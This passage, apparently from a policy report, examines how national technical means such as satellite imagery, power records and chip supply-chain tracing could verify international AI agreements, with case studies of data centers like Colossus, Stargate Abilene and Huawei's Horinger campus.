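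US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds. It had probably seen the sites already, but the researchers could publish their evidence. However, they could not tell from the domes how many missiles China would put at the sites.

Open sources can also support estimates of things that satellites can't photograph. In 2010, Kristensen and Robert Norris used budgets, treaty data and documents released under freedom-of-information law to calculate that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the government disclosed the true number, 5,113. A similar estimate for China would be less reliable because its government publishes much less.

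Companies also sell radar images, which analysts can use to find changes too small to see in a photograph. A satellite passes over a site twice on nearly the same path, and a computer compares the echoes from each patch of ground. If heavy trucks have driven over a road, the comparison may show the disturbance even when the road looks the same in two photographs. Korda thinks this method could help verify future arms-control agreements.

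He also warns that the images can be too expensive for individual researchers, that analysts may need years to learn what to look for, and that most of those outside government are self-taught. Faked or altered satellite images add to the risk of error. A government that relied on outside analysts would need its own experts to check their work.

SIPRI noted in 1991 that even quite small countries could cheaply intercept their neighbors' communications, including from their embassies. The origin, likely destination and volume of encrypted messages could still be revealing.

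The main advantage of commercial pictures for the United States may be that it can show them to others. The U.S. Army notes that they are easier to release to foreign militaries because they are unclassified. Commercial satellites can therefore serve one purpose of the open verification system that NASA's administrator proposed in 1969. A government that detects a violation with a secret system can buy a commercial picture of the same site and give it to an international agency.

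### The broader meaning in AI research

While the Army was replacing the phrase with a narrower one, some AI researchers were using it more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies it to methods that a state can use without the approval of the country it suspects: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

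Wasil and colleagues' definition partly follows earlier usage. In 1991, SIPRI also defined national technical means by their independence from the monitored country's cooperation. Its examples included submarines that tapped undersea cables, but all of them were technical. Wasil and colleagues kept the test of independence but also included non-technical means.

Some of their examples do not clearly pass their own test. They suggest regular in-person interviews to help whistleblowers whose governments block contact with inspectors, but such a government would have to admit the interviewers. As a precedent for customs analysis, they cite an American program that checks what happens to exported military equipment, but its checks after shipment may require access to the buyer. Energy monitoring would probably require permission if it meant installing measuring devices, though not if it meant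 stealing data from a power grid.

Other authors use narrower definitions. Baker defines national technical means as state-owned technologies for verifying treaties remotely. He includes the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which the treaty treats as separate from national means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses the term for satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing.

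*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups human, signals and cyber intelligence under "national intelligence activities" and treats whistleblowers separately. The paper specifies "national" because states have decades of experience spying on one another, whereas authorizing an international agency to spy on them would expose them to new risks.

### What a drafter gains or loses

The definition of national technical means matters little to a researcher listing ways to detect a violation, but it matters a great deal in a treaty, where it determines what the non-interference and concealment clauses protect.

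| Wording | What a drafter gains | What a drafter loses |
|---|---|---|
| "National technical means," undefined | Long precedent, and no need to list secret systems | Certainty about shared systems and purchased images |
| "National or multinational technical means" | Protection for systems that several states operate together | Certainty about privately owned satellites |
| "National Reconnaissance Office overhead systems" | Clarity about whose satellites are meant | Protection for every other country's systems and for sensors on the ground |
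| Satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing | A clearer idea of what each party must leave alone | Protection for methods outside the list, such as hacking |
| Any method that needs no consent from the suspected state | Coverage of insiders, customs records and bank records | A promise that governments are likely to sign |

If whistleblowers count as national technical means, a country could violate the non-interference clause by arresting an engineer for revealing state secrets after she tells a foreign embassy about an undeclared data center. Keeping bank or customs records confidential could similarly count as concealment. Few governments would accept such limits on their police and secrecy laws. Wasil and colleagues recommend a START-like commitment to non-interference only for remote sensing. A separate article would protect whistleblowers better by specifying who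 may report, to whom, and what protection they receive.

A treaty could also extend the non-interference clause to commercial satellites that supply images to a party. This would help countries without their own satellites, which might include many members of an AI agreement. But if another customer were an army using the images to choose targets, the country under attack would want to jam the satellite, and the clause might forbid it. The drafter could limit the protection to peacetime or to images of specified sites, though it is hard to jam a satellite for one customer and leave it working for another.

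## What an AI data center reveals to satellites

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat. A data center with tens of thousands of chips needs large machines to remove that heat, usually outdoors or on the roof, and heavy electrical equipment to bring in power. Satellites can photograph both kinds of equipment, though not the chips themselves.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a trained imagery analyst explains how to recognize AI data centers. The analyst had also helped label images for Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group with a public database of large AI data centers, so the two groups' findings are not fully independent.

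### The parts of a known site

The Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has every main feature on the analyst's list. An Airbus satellite photographed it on October 19, 2025. The main building stands out because of its size and flat white roof, but the building alone would be weak evidence of a data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes that xAI converted it from an Electrolux factory. A warehouse can also look much the same from above, though it usually has only trucks and loading bays around its edges.

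Grid electricity arrives through three substations, where transformers change its voltage. Each substation is a gray concrete lot with box-shaped transformers and thin steel frames that can cast sharp shadows. Natural gas turbines generate more power on site. They have round exhaust stacks and square air filters, and they stand in rows facing the same way. The backup generators, usually diesel, are smaller and look like long pale boxes in rows near the main building, with no fans on top.

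An air-cooled chiller is a container-like box with a grid of small fans that blow air over coils of refrigerant. A cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, is a bigger block with a few much wider fans. Colossus had both in October 2025, but by February 2026 the operator had disconnected or removed all the chillers.

| Part of the site | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What an analyst could confuse it with |
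|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building, flat pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouse or factory |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | Switchyard, which has no transformers |
| Gas turbines | Large units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Backup generators |
| Backup generators | Rows of long boxes without fans | 50 cm | Chillers, if the image is too coarse to show fans |
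| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few wide fans | 50 cm, or 30 cm to count fans reliably | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | Finer than 30 cm | Backup generators |

Commercial satellites can supply most of this detail, although the small fans on chillers are at the limit of what their cameras can resolve. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 m, which is enough to show cleared land and large buildings.

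No single feature is enough to identify a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, because few warehouses or factories have all three. Designs also vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, companies may put substations indoors to keep them cool, and in China a substation is often a plain rectangular building with cables coming out. Power plants can be some distance away. The turbines for Colossus 2, a larger site in the same city, are just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A substation next to a data hall may also serve a neighbor instead.

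Analysts can roughly estimate how much power a site receives from its substations. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published a satellite image of the first Colossus site that labeled an existing substation as 8 megawatts (MW) and a planned one as 150 MW. A third substation later appeared, about as large as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That matched the additional 150 MW that the utility had said it would provide. The Federation could make this inference only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation there.

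### Comparing photographs with company announcements

On October 15, 2024, Khazna, the largest data-center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. Even at 10 m resolution, it shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which a sharper image in November showed to be a road under construction. An image from May 3 already shows two fenced construction yards, so preparations had begun months earlier.

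Khazna's next announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists rejects this because an image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations. Later images are better evidence, since that one was taken 18 days before the announcement. In late May and early June, workers still appear to be adding concrete slabs to the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion on August 22. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

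Khazna also changed the opening date. In October 2024, it said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year away, although most such projects take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025, it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026. Anyone who had seen the August photograph would have known that Khazna could not meet the original date.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 show 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the October satellite image shows 12.

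The photographs that exposed the extra turbines came from an airplane. The analyst says the turbines could also have been counted in satellite images, which is probably true because the machines are large. The difference matters for a treaty because a foreign government would have needed American permission to send the airplane.

The two sites also differ in how much warning their construction gave. At Ajman, the framework was still unfinished more than 15 months after the first construction yards appeared. The Colossus building already existed, and the first work Epoch AI records there is a new road on April 24, 2024. The group estimates that by September 2, a little over four months later, the site held 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government that photographed the site only every six months could have missed the whole conversion.

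### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption, about which there is often little information, according to Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Cooling equipment is also hard to do without. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat without massive chillers.

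Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products. It uses the type and number of cooling units, and the number and width of their fans, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

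A permit for the site provides a check. It lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

which is within 1 percent of the estimate.

Other estimates are less certain. According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of it. That range probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data.

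The largest errors can come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic amount for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious external fans but can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

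The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity available to servers and networking equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true value is usually between about 70 and 140 MW when the estimate is 100 MW. To estimate the whole facility's power, including cooling, the group multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

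Cooling capacity is better evidence of how much computing a building could support than of how much it contains. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power per building, well under half of the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity in the earlier example. Ordinary overhead can't explain a gap this large. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for more powerful servers.

Analysts then convert power into chips:

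number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The overhead here covers memory, ordinary processors, networking and other equipment, and is about 1.74 for servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. If the owner has not said which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers the type from its data on which chips each company owned when the building opened.

Finally, the group multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each and divides by the speed of an H100. It uses rated speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> such operations per second.

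OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, makes a convenient example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each of its eight buildings 103 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates a B200 in this kind of server at about 1.2 kilowatts, so each building could run

103,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the building has roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents by this estimate. The database lists 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100-equivalents. Together, the eight buildings have 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents.

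Later announcements have agreed with these figures, but they are weaker confirmation of the satellite method than they appear. In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the Abilene buildings represented 618 MW, exactly 103 MW each. This confirmed a figure from Crusoe, the site's developer, rather than one that analysts had worked out from fans. Epoch AI had compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, before settling on a figure for the whole facility.

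In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the entire capacity of the first Colossus site, which it put at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW and 230,000 chips, but relied partly on Musk's public statements about the chips. Epoch's cooling calculations for the site gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

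The estimates for Colossus 2 agree more closely. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* puts its server power at about 830 MW, based on a company filing. The cooling equipment suggests about 850 MW, and the turbines about 900 MW. However, Epoch AI was checking a figure it already had, which is easier than making an estimate without one.

### Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used commercial satellite images and public Chinese sources, but had less information than is available for American sites, which have permits, utility announcements and sometimes drone footage. The campus's location was already public because an official ceremony had marked the start of construction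 in October 2023.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. An image from August 18, 2026 shows only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one building in the North zone, and no visible cooling equipment on another. The South zone's buildings have far more cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power in a given space as ordinary ones, and therefore more cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. This is a good use of the method because the buildings themselves gave no reason to treat the zones differently.

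That left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. Their combined IT capacity was 286 MW, according to the cooling model.

The images also contain clues about which buildings were running. In one, water vapor seems to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have colored "ghosts." Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that one building in the South zone still had a crane over it and no visible vapor in March 2026. By May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Three of the four buildings were operating by August, and Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in December.

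A data center can have more capacity than installed equipment, so the group also adjusted for a report that only about 76 percent of the server racks in the Horinger area were occupied. This reduces the estimate from 286 MW to about 217 MW. Excluding the fourth building lowers the total in operation to 170 MW.

To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye used data on Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after their sale. They estimated that the site had 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the 910Bs raise the total to 81,000. The researchers are 90 percent confident that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. If an agreement required countries to declare every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents, this estimate would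 be too uncertain to show whether Horinger had to be declared.

Horinger has about 18 percent as much IT power as Colossus 2 but, by the central estimate, about 7 percent of its computing capacity. Horinger's chips are less efficient, needing about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei filled the buildings with its own chips. It very likely did, because Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips and its documents describe servers of its own design at the campus. But if the same 170 MW supplied Nvidia B200s at the ratio in Abilene, Horinger would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the researchers' range, even though the cooling towers could look exactly the same.

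The study shows that analysts can apply the method in China without anyone's permission. It can't show how accurate the method is there, because Horinger has no independent figure to check the result against, like Anthropic's figure for Colossus.

### What thermal images add

Vapor and moving fans are signs that a building is running, but they don't show how much of its capacity it is using. Epoch AI says that data centers typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. A heat-sensing satellite might show whether a particular site was busy or nearly idle.

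In December 2025, the London company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Its resolution is 3.5 m, finer than the 10 m that SIPRI thought possible for infrared satellites in 1985. The image shows heat at rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu says these patterns show which parts of the facility are active.

SatVu's image of the site was a vendor's demonstration, and the intended customers included investors. The release contains no estimate of the site's power use and no independent check of which parts were running. SatVu said the image revealed "near-real-time activity," but the company had no satellite in orbit when it published it. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that SatVu's first satellite took the image before the satellite's camera failed. SatVu launched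 a replacement, HotSat-2, with the same 3.5 m resolution on March 30, 2026.

Converting such an image into megawatts would be difficult because a thermal camera measures how warm a surface is, not how much heat the building is releasing. Sunlight warms roofs, wind cools them, and an evaporative tower carries away much of its heat in water vapor. Analysts would probably need to calibrate their estimates with images of data centers whose power use they already knew, much as seismologists needed explosions of known yield. A more realistic use is to photograph the same site repeatedly at night and look for sections that have switched on. Even then, heat alone wouldn't show that a site runs AI chips, since bitcoin-mining chips like those at Rockdale also produce it.

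### The difficulty of identifying the chips

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued that the type of chip, the number of chips and the power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's analyst agrees that the images can't show chips, but replies that they can still verify construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. Images taken before a building has a roof may also show where rows of server racks will go.

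Work since 2024 has partly answered the objection. Analysts can often estimate power capacity from cooling equipment well enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, provided they identify the equipment correctly. Actual power consumption is still hard to measure.

Heim and Pilz's point about chip types has held up much better. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest power capacity of any AI data center that Epoch AI lists, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 has less power, 946 MW, but about 36 percent more computing capacity because its chips are more efficient. The effect is even clearer at Google's site in Omaha, where Epoch AI assumes that every building has the same power but later ones contain newer chips.

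| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

On these figures, the fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power. An analyst could not detect the difference by counting cooling towers. They would need to know which chips Google had bought and where it had installed them, or at least assume that a new building contains new chips.

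That assumption is less safe for an older building. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with the kind that Epoch AI assumes are in Building 3, Building 1's computing capacity would almost triple, and Google might not have to add a substation or cooling tower.

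## Finding undeclared data centers and missing chips

The studies of Colossus, Abilene and Horinger all began with a known location. A government checking an AI agreement would also have to search for data centers that nobody had reported, which is much harder than measuring one whose location is known.

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead about a data center. It looks for the site in already published satellite images, and if that fails, it uses AI tools to search for permits and other documents that give a more precise address. Once it has found the site, it takes measurements. This works best in countries that publish permits. The United States has more of the 96 data centers on Epoch AI's list than any other country, including 14 in Texas. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) covered 10 to 20 percent of the world total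 by computing power, but only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China.

Without a lead, analysts would have to examine the whole country. Development Seed, a mapping company, had a similar task when it searched for high-voltage transmission towers for the World Bank. The towers became recognizable only at about half a meter per pixel, so the company had to process tens of millions of images for each country.

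Searching imagery of an entire country is tedious but feasible. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers. At ten seconds per square kilometer, one person would need about 13 working years to search it all, and a team of 100 could finish in about seven weeks. Software could do it faster. Recognizing a data center among all the other buildings is a bigger problem.

### How small a data center satellites can find

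In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to identify data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every data center in the sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW) and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a university cluster.

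Four sites are too few to establish what the program can do. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which detection fails could be anywhere in that range. Clymer could test the program only on data centers that somebody had already identified, which are probably easier to recognize than ones a government is trying to hide.

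Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest detectable site depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also have a physical reason to expect detection to fail at about this size, since smaller data centers use ordinary cooling equipment. The table summarizes their assessment. The last column's entries for the two smallest sizes are inferred from what they write about the larger ones.

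| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Would probably escape detection |
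| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive feature outside | Would almost certainly escape detection |

A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 1 MW data center would probably use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

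Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles than satellites can, but those pictures also show only the outside of a building, and a government hiding a data center would not allow flights over it.

### Power records

A data center uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility's records could therefore reveal a data center that looks like an ordinary warehouse.

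This method also works less well for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites. Aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and bitcoin mines also use power around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

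A foreign government would probably have to steal utility records, because a state with a secret data center could tell its utilities not to cooperate. A site that generates all its own electricity might not appear in those records, though its generators and fuel supply could reveal it.

Other sensors are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Intercepted communications are likely to reveal little about training because most of the traffic passes between chips inside the data center. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even those in underground facilities, but only if someone places the instruments nearby. That would usually require access to the other country's territory, so it would not count as national technical means.

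### The problem of false leads

A search program also has to avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to consider, and five of them are undeclared data centers. A program that detects 90 percent of data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings would produce four or five correct leads and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one lead in 200 would be correct.

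No government would accept 1,000 inspections on such evidence. In 1963, Washington and Moscow could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Clymer's result for large sites is therefore only part of the answer, because the share of data centers that a program finds does not determine how many other buildings it flags.

A second check can remove most of the false leads. If power records had the same error rates as the program and their errors were unrelated to the program's, checking the flagged buildings against them would leave about 10 false leads and four correct ones, few enough that analysts could study each site closely. But a data center would have to be flagged by both checks, so the chance of detecting each one would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

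### Combining several methods

Investigators could instead follow up a warning from any one method. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one detects a site is

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that method *i* detects it, and ∏ means multiplying the terms together. Take three methods with detection rates of 50, 40 and 30 percent. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they detect 79 percent of sites.

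Wasil and colleagues compare this approach to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) similarly argues that an operator might mask any one signature of a large training site but would struggle to mask them all. The argument is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and presents no data.

The formula is too optimistic when the same cause makes several methods fail. Suppose that half of all secret data centers are carelessly hidden and half are carefully hidden. Each of three methods detects 90 percent of the careless ones and 10 percent of the careful ones, or 50 percent on average. The formula, applied to the averages, gives 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or about 88 percent. The true figures are:

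- Carelessly hidden sites: 1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 99.9 percent
- Carefully hidden sites: 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 27 percent
- All sites: about 64 percent

The figure for carefully hidden sites matters most, because a government that breaks a major treaty will probably hide its sites carefully. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for accidental gaps, since clouds don't affect a utility's records. The assumption is less reasonable for deliberate concealment, because a competent government would plan to evade both methods. Both also work less well on smaller sites.

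Investigating every building that any one method flags also produces more false leads. If three independent methods each wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 buildings, investigators would have nearly 3,000 to check. They would probably rank the buildings by the combined strength of the evidence and start with the most suspicious.

### How quickly a hidden site could break a limit

Whether it matters that satellites may miss a data center with 10,000 chips depends on what those chips could do before anyone found them. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. They would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the training limit in one draft treaty, in

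10<sup>24</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. A site with 1,000 chips would take about a month.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit.

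| Chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites are fairly well suited to detecting violations of a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A violator would need about 100,000 chips to reach that limit within a year, and a site that large is difficult to hide. Satellites are not suited to a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because a site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month and looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above.

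Investigators could find an undeclared data center too late to prevent a violation. American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar well before the Soviets could finish it, but the operator of an AI data center can break a training limit within days of starting it up and then copy the finished model elsewhere. To enforce a low limit, investigators therefore need to find the site during construction or already know where the chips are.

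### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also estimate how many chips the world's factories have made and subtract the ones they can account for. The remainder is an upper limit on how much compute anyone could be hiding.

Counting AI chips is feasible because their supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to a UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

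Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for a rough count. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

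A million chips is a very loose limit on what someone could hide, since that many would fill ten data centers with 100,000 chips each. The true amount could also be higher, because knowing who owns a chip does not mean knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified data centers holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates the difference. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's records of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. A list of owners would show Megaspeed with all 136,000, even though about 50,000 appear to be missing. Exposing the gap required someone to check what was in the buildings as well as the import figures.

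The count must also include chips from outside the usual supply chain. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, and estimates that this is less than 1 percent of the computing capacity produced by American competitors. Even that small share would equal about 570,000 H100s if each chip matched Huawei's Ascend 910C.

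The United States and China would have unequal access to the evidence. Washington can demand sales records from Nvidia and has leverage over TSMC, but it has no such access to Huawei's factories. Beijing knows what Huawei makes but would have to estimate American purchases from public reports or espionage. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to track every new chip from the factory to a declared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that investigators would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement. But this tracking requires cooperation or inspectors, so national technical means alone can't provide it.

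### What smuggling reveals about the missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed shows that many chips can disappear from a supply chain even when a powerful government is trying to control it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's.

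Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One started with indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate channels. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90 percent of that comes from two of them, Megaspeed's missing chips and an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases, which resulted in an estimate of about 530,000.

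The other estimate started with the market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes a share between 10 and 80 percent, with 25 percent as the middle value. If 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were confirmed, for example, the estimated total would be 250,000 at 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. The middle value comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

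Other researchers have published similar estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based much of its market model on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

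The evidence on individual sales is stronger. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for restricted chips, many with photographs. Sellers told reporters they used foreign shell companies and mislabeled shipments. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

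*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarizes a Reuters report that American authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves. A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but only for a shipment that someone already had reason to choose.

Buyers sometimes reveal their chip purchases in public procurement documents. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, some of which show it acquiring advanced American chips. Such documents are more useful for estimating the total number of chips than for finding a secret project, because its managers would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers.

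Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling corresponds to about 466,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the 4.5 million it could not trace to a named owner. The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips, and would have to declare them under an agreement. They are a problem mainly because the United States would have no reliable list to check China's declaration against.

### Whistleblowers and spies

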